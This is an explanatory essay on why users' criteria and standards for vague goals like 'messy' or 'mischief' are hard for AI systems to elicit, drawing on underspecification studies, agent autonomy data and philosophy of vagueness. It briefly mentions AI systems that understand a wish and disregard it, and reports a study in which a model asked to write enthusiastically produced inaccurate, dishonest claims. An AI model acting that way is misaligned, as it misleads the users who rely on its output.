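# Specifying subjective and high-level goals for AI systems: why users' criteria and constraints are hard to elicit

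## What a request leaves for an AI system to decide

People give work to AI systems much as they give it to each other, in a sentence or two of ordinary language. Most of these systems run on large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to follow instructions. A growing number are agents, which can also act by running code, sending messages, changing files or moving a robot's arm. The instructions stay short while the work gets longer. The system has to fill in whatever the user leaves out, and when success depends on the user's own taste or judgement, it often can't look up the missing details anywhere.

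Suppose someone tells a household robot, "My study is a mess, tidy it up," and a parent about to start cooking tells a system with a camera in the playroom, "Watch the children and tell me if they get into mischief." A neighbour who had known the household for years could act on either request as it stands, but a system without that knowledge would have a lot to decide first.

### From the request to the standard

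The *request* is the words the user gives the system. The *goal* is what the user wants those words to bring about, such as a room they can work in again, or an hour in which nobody gets hurt and the parent doesn't have to check the playroom. A system can easily satisfy the request without achieving the goal. A robot that swept everything on the desk into a cardboard box would arguably have tidied the study, but its owner would be worse off. Both goals are also *high-level*, meaning that they name what matters (order, safety, good behaviour) without saying how to measure it. A measurable target such as "fewer than five objects on the desk" is hardly what the owner wants.

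A *criterion* is a respect in which the user judges one result better than another, such as how much of the floor is clear, or how quickly the owner can find last year's tax return. Criteria can conflict, since clearing the floor quickly can mean putting things where they are hard to find. A criterion only ranks results, while the *standard* is the point in the ranking, on one criterion or several combined, at which the user counts a result as good enough, or a room as messy. Two people may agree that fewer papers on a desk is better and still disagree on whether eight papers make a mess. A *constraint* is a limit that the result, or the way of reaching it, has to respect however good the result is otherwise. If the owner wants nothing thrown away, a spotless study with one letter missing is a failure.

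An *interpretation* is one reading of a request, precise enough to make clear what counts as fulfilling it. "Put every loose object on a shelf or in a drawer and discard nothing" is one interpretation of the request about the study; "make the room look the way it did on Sunday" is another. A request that leaves several interpretations open usually suffers from *underspecification*, the absence of information that would change what the system should do. Every request omits many details, and most of these omissions are harmless. The robot can tidy the study without knowing the colour of the walls, but it needs to know whether the stack of paper by the window is rubbish or a half-sorted manuscript. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person's criteria, standards and constraints into a form a system can use, such as asking a question, offering a pair of photographs to choose between,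 or making a rough first attempt for the person to correct.

Before the robot moves anything, it needs to decide what counts as messy, a word with no sharp boundary. It needs to know which meaning the owner had in mind, since a study ready for work and a study ready for visitors call for different arrangements. It needs to know what to leave alone, such as the unfinished chess game on the side table, which the owner has not mentioned because people seldom list the limits they take for granted. It also needs to know when to stop, since after clearing the floor it could go on to the drawers and then the filing. For the camera system, the hardest part is probably deciding what counts as "mischief". If it reports every raised voice, the parent will switch it off, and if it waits until there is no doubt, the child will already have drawn on the wall.

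Researchers who study software agents have drawn up similar lists. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts missing information into four kinds: the goal (what the agent should deliver), constraints (such as rules and thresholds), input (which data to use) and context (knowledge of the field). *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looked at what people leave out, using two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches for documents and writes a long answer with citations. Where a researcher had rephrased a question after reading the answer, the study compared the first version with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained something the first had lacked. Of those 176, 45% added a limit of scope (a period, place or population), 37% the precise technical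 term, and 33% a preference about the answer itself. Three people make a small sample, but they had research training and were asking about their own subjects, and they still supplied the missing detail only after an answer had come back without it.

Wen and colleagues also distinguish gaps that an agent can close by searching further from gaps that only the user can close. The robot can learn where the atlases go by looking at the shelves, but it has to ask whether the owner has finished with the stack by the window.

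### Failures that look alike

The owner comes home to find a pile of papers gone from the study and the books in an order that makes no sense. The robot may have lacked the owner's standard and worked to a different one. It may have had the standard but been unable to meet it, because its gripper crumples loose sheets and it cannot read the spines. Or it may have had the standard and been able to meet it, but disregarded it. The room would look the same in all three cases, so the owner cannot tell from it what to do next.

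These failures need different remedies. A robot with a clumsy gripper needs better hardware or more training. If a system understands a wish but disregards it, the problem is one of control, and a longer, more careful request will not fix it. Elicitation helps when the system lacked the user's standard, and goals are hard to specify because that standard is hard to convey.

One way to tell a missing standard from a missing ability is to change only what the system is told and see whether the result changes. Wen and colleagues did this with three research agents. They took questions from three existing benchmarks, used a language model to remove the scope, the technical terms, the preferences or all of these, and had each agent answer both the full and the reduced versions. A second model scored both answers against the full question. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered scores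 significantly for most agents and benchmarks. However, for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. The agents' answers to the full questions showed that they could do the work. When given the reduced questions, they produced well-sourced answers to somewhat different questions, and most often gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

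When the questions were reduced, fewer of the words in the agents' searches came from the user's question, and in most cases more came from neither the question, earlier searches, nor any retrieved document. Wen and colleagues take these untraced words as a sign that the agents used what they had learned in training to fill the gaps. Removing only the user's preferences did less harm, and the effect was often not statistically significant. That result may not apply to a request to tidy a room, which consists of little besides preferences, whereas a question about fracture rates still has a subject without them.

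### How often users say too little

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, provides the best available count for everyday use. It analysed a random sample of 249,834 conversations from the website of Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, between 25 April and 9 May 2026. To protect privacy, the Stanford team never saw the conversations. The team wrote the questions, Anthropic used a language model to label each conversation, and the team received the totals.

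One of the labels was friction, which Shao and colleagues define as "any conversational event that impedes or slows a user's progress toward their goal". This broad definition covers misunderstandings, wrong outputs, disappointed expectations and rounds of clarification, and 49.7% of conversations contained some friction. The labelling model then classified the main source of friction in each of these conversations. In 18.8% of them, the user had said too little. In another 42.0%, the user had said too little and the model had then misread the request, and each problem made the other worse. Limits of the model's ability accounted for 28.5%, and hallucination, or confidently stating false things, for 8.3%.

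In total, underspecification played a part in about 61% of the conversations with friction, or roughly three in ten of all conversations. It was a more common source of trouble than any limit on the model's abilities. On a six-point scale of how precisely people worded their requests, the most common score was 2, meaning a general direction with some context but little precision. People wrote more precisely when the stakes were high, but only by about a fifth.

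The gap can be small, as in an example the team took from a public collection of chats. A user asked for a comic script for a show in which "NK" answers the web's most asked questions, and the assistant wrote one about North Korea. The user explained in one line that "NK" meant the Night King, a villain in the television series *Game of Thrones*. The assistant then wrote a second script, which was about the right character and just as fluent as the first.

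The total is more trustworthy than its breakdown by cause. Deciding whether a user said too little or the model read too carelessly often means assigning blame, and a language model made those decisions. Shao and colleagues tuned each label on ten public conversations until the labeling model agreed with their own reading, but they could not check the results against the Claude conversations. The total could also be too high or too low. Friction includes slips that took one line to fix, like the Night King, but not cases where a user accepted an answer based on a misreading and never noticed, because nothing in those conversations indicates a problem. The labels also have no separate category for a model that understood a request and disregarded it, so any such cases are counted under other labels.

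### Agents that work out of sight

In a chat, the user reads each reply soon after it arrives, so a wrong guess wastes little work. Shao and colleagues found that users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting the misunderstanding directly. Their sample excludes Anthropic's agent products, where the user may not be watching while the system works.

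How long agents run unwatched varies widely. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), half of all stretches of work by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, ended within about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one stretch in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Newcomers let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Those figures are already old. In October, Knudsen (2026) reported in *Open AI lanserer KI-agenter som kan jobbe for deg hele døgnet* that OpenAI was launching agents called Dots that can work for a user around the clock. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

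Greater ability does not by itself close the gap. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the research organisation METR, is probably the best-known measure of agents' progress. It estimates the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR deliberately uses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check, and points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations and tacit knowledge. The rising estimates show that agents are getting better at meeting the standards they are given, but do not measure how well agents guess standards that the user left unstated.

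A wrong guess grows more expensive with the length of the run because later steps build on it. Gulati and colleagues give the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it turns out that the user meant fiscal quarters rather than calendar ones. They put the idea as an inequality. Let V(t) be the value of learning the missing fact at step t, that is, how much better the agent then does than if it never learned it, and let C(t) be the share of its actions that already depend on that fact. Then

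V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t)),

because the agent cannot take back what it has already done. Read strictly, their definition counts only the actions up to step t, so a single first step that depends on the goal would bring the value to zero. The inequality makes better sense with C as a share of the whole run. Either way, the goal is the costliest thing to get wrong, since nearly every action depends on it from the start.

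Gulati and colleagues gave agents incomplete instructions and supplied the missing piece at a fixed point in the run. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On a benchmark of short tool-using tasks, agents solved 40% of tasks if they never received the goal and 80% if they had it from the beginning. They solved 78% when the goal arrived a tenth of the way through and 50% when it arrived at three tenths. By seven tenths, receiving it no longer helped. In code repair, agents that learned the goal nine tenths of the way through still solved 71%, against 46% without it, perhaps because an agent can easily rewrite a patch. On a set of simulated office tasks, the agents failed so often that timing made no visible difference. The steep decline therefore appeared on only one benchmark, where the goal figures come from just 18 combinations of task and model. The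 benefit of a late correction seems to depend on how easily the agent can undo its earlier work.

Mistakes in tidying are hard to undo. A robot that assumes loose paper is rubbish will throw out every sheet in the room, and the bags may be on the kerb before the owner checks. The camera system's mistakes can be even harder to catch, because if it misjudges what counts as misbehaviour, it may send no alert. After an hour without one, the parent assumes the children are behaving well.

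Some agents may soon work without a natural point for a person to check on them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing such a mode in August for Codex, its coding agent. The agent would keep working until the user explicitly put it to sleep, and would set itself follow-up tasks based on what it knew about the user from earlier sessions. A household robot that worked this way would have to decide for itself when the study was tidy enough, and then which room to start on next.

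## Why words like "messy" and "mischief" have no fixed boundary

A robot that has to decide when the study is tidy enough needs a point at which the room stops being messy. The owner probably can't say where that point is, despite having used the word since childhood. Philosophers call words like "messy" and "mischief" *vague*, meaning that they have no sharp boundary, so some cases are neither clearly in nor clearly out.

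### One sock at a time

Suppose a bedroom is tidy except for 500 socks on the floor, and a robot picks them up one by one. The following argument seems to show that the robot can never make the room tidy.

1. A room with 500 socks on the floor is messy.
2. If a room with 500 socks on the floor is messy, then so is a room with 499.
3. If a room with 499 socks on the floor is messy, then so is a room with 498.
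4. The same holds for every further sock, down to the last: if a room with one sock on the floor is messy, then so is a room with none.
5. Therefore, a room with no socks on the floor is messy.

The first premise is plainly true. Each "if" premise also looks true, because removing a single sock never seems to make a messy room tidy. The argument only repeats one elementary step 500 times, yet its conclusion is false. It also works in reverse. An empty floor isn't messy, and adding one sock never makes a tidy floor messy, so a floor with 500 socks isn't messy either, and a robot that reasoned this way would never start cleaning.

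This is the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, revised August 2025) gives three conditions for it. The cases must form a series along some scale, each case must differ only slightly from the next, and the word must apply to the first case but not the last. Many words in everyday requests, such as "short", "soon", "cheap" and "quiet", meet all three. The philosopher Dorothy Edgington found the same pattern in procrastination, where it never matters whether one does an unwelcome task today or tomorrow.

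If the room is messy at the start and tidy at the end, it seems that removing one particular sock must have made it tidy. Nobody can say which sock, and the main responses to the paradox explain this differently.

### Whether there is a boundary to find

Timothy Williamson argues that one of the "if" premises is false. On his view, called epistemicism, some exact number of socks, say 37, is the smallest that makes the room messy, but nobody can find out what that number is. The boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word, in a way too complex for anyone to work out. Knowledge here also needs a margin for error, so a person can know that a room with 38 socks is messy only if a room with 37 is messy too. If the boundary is 37, nobody can know that a room with 37 socks is messy, because a room with 36 is not, and anyone who calls it messy is right by luck.

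If Williamson is right, careful questions can only narrow the boundary to a zone, because the owner's answers inside the zone are guesses. The hidden boundary would also belong to the language as a whole, but the robot needs the owner's standard for this job. An owner who expects visitors may want the robot to keep working well past the point where "messy" applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the theory's defenders find it counterintuitive, and objects that it explains one unknowable thing by two others, the full pattern of a word's use and the function that determines the boundary from that use.

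Most other theorists attribute the lack of a clear boundary to the word's meaning rather than to our ignorance. Supervaluationists hold that usage permits many ways of making "messy" precise, perhaps any cut-off from 15 to 60 socks. A statement is true if it holds on all of them, false if it fails on all of them, and otherwise neither. It is then true that some sock makes the difference, since one does on every cut-off, but this is not true of any particular sock. Critics find that hard to accept. Recording a range instead of a number is still a sensible way to apply the theory to elicitation. The robot can then act without asking at 100 socks or at five, while within the range the owner's word leaves the matter open. The ends of the range are also vague, so the record is approximate.

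Degree theorists would say that "this room is messy" can be true to degree 0.7. Each "if" premise is then slightly less than completely true, and the shortfalls add up over 500 steps. A system can easily store such scores, but someone has to justify choosing 0.7 over 0.65, and the robot still needs a cutoff degree at which to stop.

Delia Graff Fara kept Williamson's sharp boundary but held that it moves with the speaker's interests. Someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard will treat two trees of almost equal height as the same, especially when looking at both, because telling them apart takes more effort than it is worth. On this account, an elicitor who shows the owner two nearly identical rooms and asks where the mess begins would keep moving the boundary somewhere else, and has a better chance of finding it by asking what the room is for.

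Perhaps the most useful theory here is Diana Raffman's, which argues that a vague word has many permissible stopping places and that the choice between them is arbitrary. Someone working down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 to 20 may stop calling them old at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. An owner who stops at 20 socks on Monday and 30 on Thursday hasn't made a mistake either, and may still want the same thing, so a system that averaged the two to find the "real" boundary would be estimating something that doesn't exist. In earlier work, Raffman also suggested that when speakers switch their verdict, they become inclined to reclassify the cases they have just judged. If so, the order in which an elicitor shows the rooms will affect the answers.

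A few philosophers, among them Peter Unger, accept the paradox and conclude that words like "heap" apply to nothing. If they are right, no room has ever been messy, but the owner still wants the robot to pick up the socks. Whichever theory is correct, the robot needs a stopping point that the owner will accept, and none of these theories gives the owner an exact one to report.

### Messy for what kind of room

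"Messy" is a gradable adjective, one that combines with "very" and "more". According to the linguist Christopher Kennedy and others, such an adjective places things on a scale, and its plain form ("the room is messy") applies when a thing reaches a standard set by context. The standard depends partly on a *comparison class*, the group of things the speaker is judging against. For example, 1.4 metres is tall for a seven-year-old but short for an adult. *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*, a paper on words for quantities, illustrates the same dependence with "many", which means a different number for bananas in a fruit bowl than for people on the New York subway. The owner of the study may be comparing it with other people's studies, the rest of the house, or how it looked last month, and each comparison would give the robot a different stopping point.

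Some gradable adjectives have a fixed boundary because their standard is the end of the scale. Strictly speaking, a desk is empty when nothing is on it. "Leave the desk empty" therefore needs no cut-off, but the owner may not want everything removed.

A single scale is also too simple for "messy". Grinsell, in *An argument for vagueness with holes*, points out that even "heap" depends on at least height and width. Messiness depends on dirt, clutter, things out of place and perhaps smell. Linguists call these the word's dimensions; they are criteria in the sense already introduced. Kennedy once suggested in passing that such adjectives have several meanings, so that a "large" city is large either in population or in area. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, disagree, because people can also use "large" for an overall judgement that takes in both. If Kennedy's suggestion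 held for "messy", the robot would only need to ask whether the owner meant dirt or clutter. If the owner is making an overall judgement, the robot also has to learn how the criteria combine.

### Two people and two rooms

Room A contains two dirty plates and no loose paper. Room B contains eight piles of paper and no plates. Marta and Joe agree that only plates and piles make a room messy, that the points for each are added to get a score, and that a room scoring 9 or more is messy. They differ only in how many points they give each plate and each pile.

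| | Room A: 2 dirty plates | Room B: 8 piles of paper |
|---|---|---|
| Marta (5 per plate, 1 per pile) | 2 × 5 = 10, messy | 8 × 1 = 8, not messy |
| Joe (1 per plate, 2 per pile) | 2 × 1 = 2, not messy | 8 × 2 = 16, messy |

Marta and Joe disagree about whether each room is messy and about which is messier. A robot that asked them only how high a score is too high would get the answer "9" from both and wrongly conclude that they agreed. Changing Marta's cut-off would not reproduce Joe's judgments, because she scores room A above room B, and any cut-off low enough to make B messy also makes A messy.

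If each plate has weight *p* and each pile has weight *q*, room A is messier when 2*p* > 8*q*, that is, when one plate counts for more than four piles. Few people could say whether a dirty plate is as bad as three piles of paper or five. Suppose Marta is sure that a pile counts as 1 but can only place a plate somewhere between 3 and 6. Room A then scores between 6 and 12, and room B scores 8. D'Ambrosio and Hedden propose that a statement is determinately true when it holds on every admissible way of combining the criteria, and determinately false when it fails on every one. By that test, "room B is messy" is determinately false, while "room A is messy" and "room A is messier than room B" are neither determinately true nor determinately false. The comparison doesn't depend on the cut-off, so an elicitor can't escape vagueness just by asking which of two rooms is worse, although that question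 works well enough when the rooms differ in only one respect.

It would not be enough, either, to learn how the owner ranks rooms on each criterion separately. D'Ambrosio and Hedden show this by adapting a theorem that Kenneth Arrow proved about combining people's preferences, with criteria in place of people. Suppose each criterion gives only a ranking, there is no common scale for comparing one criterion with another, and there are at least three rooms. Then no rule for turning those rankings into a complete and consistent overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

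- It works for every possible set of rankings.
- A room that is messier on every criterion is messier overall.
- The order of two rooms depends only on how those two rooms stand on the criteria.
- No single criterion always decides the matter.

D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that at least one of the assumptions fails for most words like "healthy". They don't call these words incoherent, since people use them successfully all the time. Marta's sum drops the assumption that plates and piles share no scale, so it needs an exchange rate between them, which an elicitor would have to get from her. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* deals with criteria that need different kinds of scale, where even the form of the rate can be unclear. For instance, anyone can count plates, but an owner may only be able to rank rooms by how cramped they feel.

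Adding up the scores for each criterion is also an assumption. *Tests of scale structure in multidimensional adjectives* contrasts adding criteria with multiplying them, and gives health as a case for multiplication, because one life-threatening disease makes a person unhealthy however well they are otherwise. Suppose a system rates a room's tidiness from 0 to 1 on four criteria, and the room gets 1 for the floor, the desk and the shelves but 0.1 for smell. Adding the scores gives 3.1 out of 4, which suggests a tidy room with a small flaw, while multiplying them gives 0.1 out of 1. Someone who could smell rotting food in the room would probably choose multiplication.

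So to predict whether Marta will call a room messy, a system needs her criteria, their weights and the rule that combines them, her standard, and the comparison class she has in mind. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) divide the sources of disagreement similarly. They imagine three people deciding whether chess and hiking are sports. One thinks a sport needs competition, and the other two think it needs physical effort. This disagreement comes from *criterial vagueness*, uncertainty about which conditions count. The two who care about effort may still disagree over whether hiking takes enough of it, because of *degree vagueness*. Asking users for a cut-off addresses only degree vagueness, and an elicitor who doesn't know that two users have different criteria may keep adjusting the cut-off without ever fitting both.

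### What counts as mischief

When a playroom camera records a child tipping a cup of water onto the carpet, whether that is mischief depends on things the picture may not show. The child may have slipped, or may have wanted to see the carpet change colour. The water may have missed a nearby laptop or gone into it. A one-year-old pouring water is hardly up to mischief, but an eight-year-old probably is. And a grandparent may laugh at something a tired parent would want to stop at once.

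These considerations don't add up like points for plates and piles. More harm makes an unintended act a worse accident rather than more mischief, and it eventually makes an intentional act, such as setting fire to the curtains, too serious to count as mischief. The word therefore has a blurred boundary at each end. The parent who asked for alerts about mischief certainly wants one about the fire, but a system that applied the word precisely would not send it.

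"Mischief" also carries a judgement. Philosophers divide evaluative concepts into thin ones, such as good and wrong, and thick ones, such as kind, selfish and cruel. Vayrynen (2016) explains in *Thick Ethical Concepts* that applying a thick concept somehow involves both evaluation and a substantial amount of non-evaluative description. To call an act mischief is to describe it (a child, a broken rule, usually some fun) and to disapprove of it, often with affection. Philosophers dispute whether the two parts can be separated. If they can, someone could write down the descriptive part and give it to the camera system as a rule. John McDowell argued that they may not be separable, because a person who didn't understand the point of the evaluation might be unable to apply the word to new cases. Hiding Grandad's glasses and feeding peas to the dog look nothing alike, but they belong together because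 of how a parent sees them. McDowell's argument does not show that a machine must fail at the task. A language model that has read thousands of stories about naughty children might predict what most parents would call mischief without disapproving of anything, though that would not settle what this particular parent would call mischief.

Two parents can disagree about peas and the dog without either seeming to have made a mistake. Max Kölbel calls this *faultless disagreement*, and the standard examples are matters of taste, such as whether a dish is tasty or a ride is fun. The two speakers seem to contradict each other, which they would not be doing if "fun" just meant "fun for me". Peter Lasersohn's solution is that both are talking about the same claim, whose truth depends on whose judgement is used as the standard. Verheyen and colleagues extend Kölbel's idea beyond taste to disagreements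 over whether something belongs in an ordinary category such as sport.

Under Lasersohn's proposal, the camera doesn't have to work out which parent is right about mischief in general, because the person who made the request sets the standard. But this means it can use other parents' answers only as a first guess, however many of them agree.

Mischief is also hard to define by a list of features because it takes so many forms. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked readers to look for something common to all games. Board games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall have overlapping features, but they don't all seem to share any one feature. Wittgenstein compared this to the resemblance within a family, where some members share a nose and others a walk. If mischief has the same structure, a checklist that requires every feature will miss obvious cases,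 while requiring only one will cause many false alerts.

### Writing the definition in advance

One objection with some merit is that people can stipulate a boundary. A legislature can set a voting age by picking a number, without studying the meaning of "adult". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that requires a body to have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which excluded Pluto. The owner of the study has more authority over that room than the Union has over Pluto, and can declare that it counts as messy if more than five objects are on the floor.

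Friedrich Waismann argued in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, that no definition of an everyday or scientific word covers every possibility. People use the word "cat" without much trouble, but they would not know whether to apply it to one that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. Waismann called this *open texture* and distinguished it from vagueness. He thought more precise rules could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every case that might raise a doubt.

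The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the idea with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly excludes cars, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Lon Fuller replied that even the clear cases can become doubtful, as when local people want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Hart argued that rule-makers cannot avoid unclear cases because they don't know what situations will arise and because their aim is itself partly undecided. The people who wrote the park rule wanted to protect peace and quiet from cars. They had not considered whether to give up some of that quiet for children in electric toy cars, and until the question comes up, they may have no preference about it.

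Neither side has quite refuted the other, because "settle" can mean two things. A definition can assign a verdict to every case if the owner adds that anything not covered counts as tidy. The claim that no definition can do this is therefore false, and any program that has to return "yes" or "no" is a counterexample. It is much harder to write a definition whose verdicts the owner will accept when the cases arise. Under the five-object rule, a sleeping cat, a box of Christmas presents and a guest's suitcase all count towards the limit, while a bucketful of spilled sugar could count as one object or several million. The owner can patch the rule for each of these cases, but only after thinking of it or seeing it happen.

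Stipulation therefore helps more in some cases than in others. If Raffman is right that the stopping places in the borderline zone are equally permissible, the owner loses nothing by picking five objects over six. But arbitrary weights can give the wrong result. If Marta had accepted Joe's weights just to have a rule, the robot would have left the dirty plates where they were. And a stipulated definition of mischief does little for a parent who is mainly worried about whatever the children think of next.

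### Theories of vagueness in AI design

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) focus on the word "safe" as applied to AI systems that affect many people. They match three philosophical views of vagueness with three kinds of feedback that designers of AI systems tend to favour.

Dobbe and colleagues pair epistemicism with *preference learning*, in which a system infers what people want from what they do and choose. Their main example is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that a machine should aim only to realise human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. The link is the assumption that a definite answer exists and that more data will bring it closer. Dobbe and colleagues object that behaviour is sometimes too sparse to learn from, and that collecting more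 of it may require surveillance or invite manipulation. A camera that watched the parents as well as the children, to learn what annoys the parents, would face this objection.

The second view is that nothing in the world makes one boundary preferable to another. Even someone who knew everything about a pile of sand could not argue for one cut-off over its neighbour. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with the belief that human values are too varied for any single scheme. They also connect it with *refusal*, which means rejecting a system outright as unsuitable, as some critics have urged for facial recognition, but they doubt that refusal alone leads to anything better.

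On the third view, a community of speakers sets a word's boundary by agreement. Persians and Romans might draw the line for "heap" in different places and both be right by their own rules. Dobbe and colleagues associate this view with research on fairness in algorithms, which has produced many competing definitions, and with feedback about whether outcomes are equitable. They object that this approach leaves designers or the people affected to choose among the definitions.

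Preference learning and epistemicism are less closely linked than they seem. Williamson holds that the boundary is unknowable, so his theory gives no reason to expect that more data will reveal it. Preference learning also doesn't require a sharp boundary, since a system could learn a range of acceptable weights. Dobbe and colleagues' main claim, that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve vagueness, is better supported. D'Ambrosio and Hedden's framework, which is deliberately neutral between theories of vagueness, can represent every weighting that Marta's use of "messy" leaves open, but it doesn't determine which one the robot should use.

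Dobbe and colleagues also distinguish *normative uncertainty*, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from *normative indeterminacy*, where no prior standard exists. The distinction also applies within a single household. If plates have always bothered Marta more than paper, a robot can learn this by watching what she clears away first. If she has never had to weigh one against the other, watching her will not help, and she will have to decide.

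Their remedy for indeterminacy is deliberation among the people affected, with channels for dissent. They define dissent as feedback that challenges the specification itself instead of adding another data point within it. Most of their argument concerns politics and doesn't apply to one person's study, but this part does. A robot that only asks Marta to choose between two photographs gives her no way to say that she doesn't care about plates or paper this week because she is looking for her passport.

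## How far people and AI models differ in what such words mean

Marta and Joe, who weigh plates and paper so differently, are invented. Real people might agree much more closely about what ordinary words mean. If they do, a robot could learn one meaning of "messy" and use it in every house. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether people share meanings in this way by estimating how many different meanings they hold for a common word.

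### One word, many versions

In the first experiment, 1,799 people in the United States answered questions, half of them about animals and half about politicians. Each person got one target, such as "finch", and answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Every question came up twice, and each time participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

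People gave the same answer to a repeated question 88% of the time, so they were not picking at random, but the repeats came within one sitting and can't show whether people would answer the same way next month. Marti and colleagues report that agreement between different people averaged 50%, and conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never below one half. The reported figure for some words is as low as 33%, so these percentages must measure something other than the chance that two people agree. Better evidence comes from how the study sorted people into groups.

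It is hard to tell whether two people think of finches differently or think of them alike but answer a little carelessly. If they differ only by carelessness, they should disagree about as often as one person disagrees with their own answers, on 12% of the questions, or roughly four of the 36. Carelessness alone is very unlikely to make two people disagree on 15. Marti and colleagues applied this reasoning to everyone at once with a statistical model. It sorts participants into clusters, assumes that everyone in a cluster has the same probability of giving each answer, and sets the noise so that two answers from the same cluster match 88% of the time. The model is also weighted towards few clusters. Before it takes any answers into account, the chance that the hundredth person will need a new cluster is only 1 in 100, so it adds one only when carelessness explains the answers poorly.

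With up to 100 people per word, this method found 5 to 13 clusters for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same cluster ranged from 14% to 70% for the animals and from 13% to 33% for the politicians.

Marti and colleagues borrowed a method from ecology to estimate how many versions they had missed. If many species turn up only once in a sample of a forest, the sample has probably missed others. For large samples, the basic formula adds *a*²/2*b* to the number of species seen, where *a* is the number seen once and *b* the number seen twice. Ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, would give 10 + 16/4 = 14. A refined formula gave totals from about 5 to 50, and Marti and colleagues estimated that there were ten to thirty or more versions, even for common nouns.

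A second experiment, with 1,000 people, used yes-or-no questions about features and found similar numbers of clusters. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that people may have disagreed about what "graceful" means rather than about seals. That kind of disagreement would matter more for understanding words like "messy".

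Marti and colleagues did not measure how many versions of "messy" people hold, but it would be surprising if people agreed more closely about "messy" than about "finch". Two people in different clusters for "finch" would probably still point to the same birds, and they may have answered differently only because one was thinking of habitat and the other of body shape. But people with different criteria for "messy" will apply the word to different rooms.

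### Why people leave their own standard out

Participants guessed on average that about two thirds of people would share their answer, whether almost nobody did or as many as 80% did. Their guesses rose only for answers that nearly everyone gave. Psychologists call the general tendency to overestimate how many others share one's views the false consensus effect. Inattention is unlikely to explain these guesses, since participants made them alongside answers that they repeated reliably.

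Marti and colleagues' result suggests why people word requests so loosely, although the study was not about requests. An owner who assumes that most people would call the same rooms messy has little reason to add "and I mean the plates". Someone who expects two thirds of people to agree also expects a third to disagree, though, and might explain further if the job mattered. The harder problem is that people guessed nearly the same level of agreement whether their opinion was common or rare. A short request has room for one or two clarifications, which should cover whatever is unusual about the owner's standard, but the owner can't tell what that is. Marta might tell the robot to clear the floor, which it would have done anyway, and never mention the plates.

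### What a word does to a model's output

A language model can usually give a good definition of "enthusiastic", but the definition may not match what the model does when a user asks for enthusiastic writing. *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) defines a word's *operational semantics* as how the model changes its output when the word is in the prompt. The paper presents a method for finding words whose operational semantics would surprise users.

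1. They ask the model for an "enthusiastic" article on some topic and keep the result.
2. They take the same request without the adjective and calculate how the numbers that represent it inside the model would have to change to make the enthusiastic article more likely. In mathematical terms, this is the gradient of the article's log-probability with respect to those numbers. Averaging over 100 requests gives a direction for "enthusiastic".
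3. They repeat this for other words and compare the directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point opposite ways. For Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, they counted two words as similar at 0.98 or above and as dissimilar below −0.5. The result is the model's thesaurus.
4. For each pair that the model's thesaurus marks as similar or dissimilar, three people judge whether they would expect writing with one quality to have more of the other. Only unanimous verdicts go into the human thesaurus.
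5. They look for clashes. If the model treats two words as similar and people would not expect the qualities to go together, the pair is an *unexpected side effect*. If people expect two qualities to go together and the model treats the words as dissimilar, it is an *inadequate update*, as when a request for a "thorough" text does not produce a more detailed one.

Each clash is only a prediction, because the gradient is an approximation. To test the predictions, Jones and colleagues had the model write on 100 topics with and without the adjective, and used GPT-4, a stronger model, to compare each pair of texts. Asking Llama 3 8B to be "enthusiastic" made its writing more "dishonest" 97% of the time, and asking it to be "humorous" made its writing more "inaccurate" every time. In one example, the model wrote a sober summary when simply asked for an article on the James Webb Space Telescope's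 latest findings. When asked to be enthusiastic, it wrote that the telescope had found water vapour in the atmosphere of Mars, possibly a sign of life.

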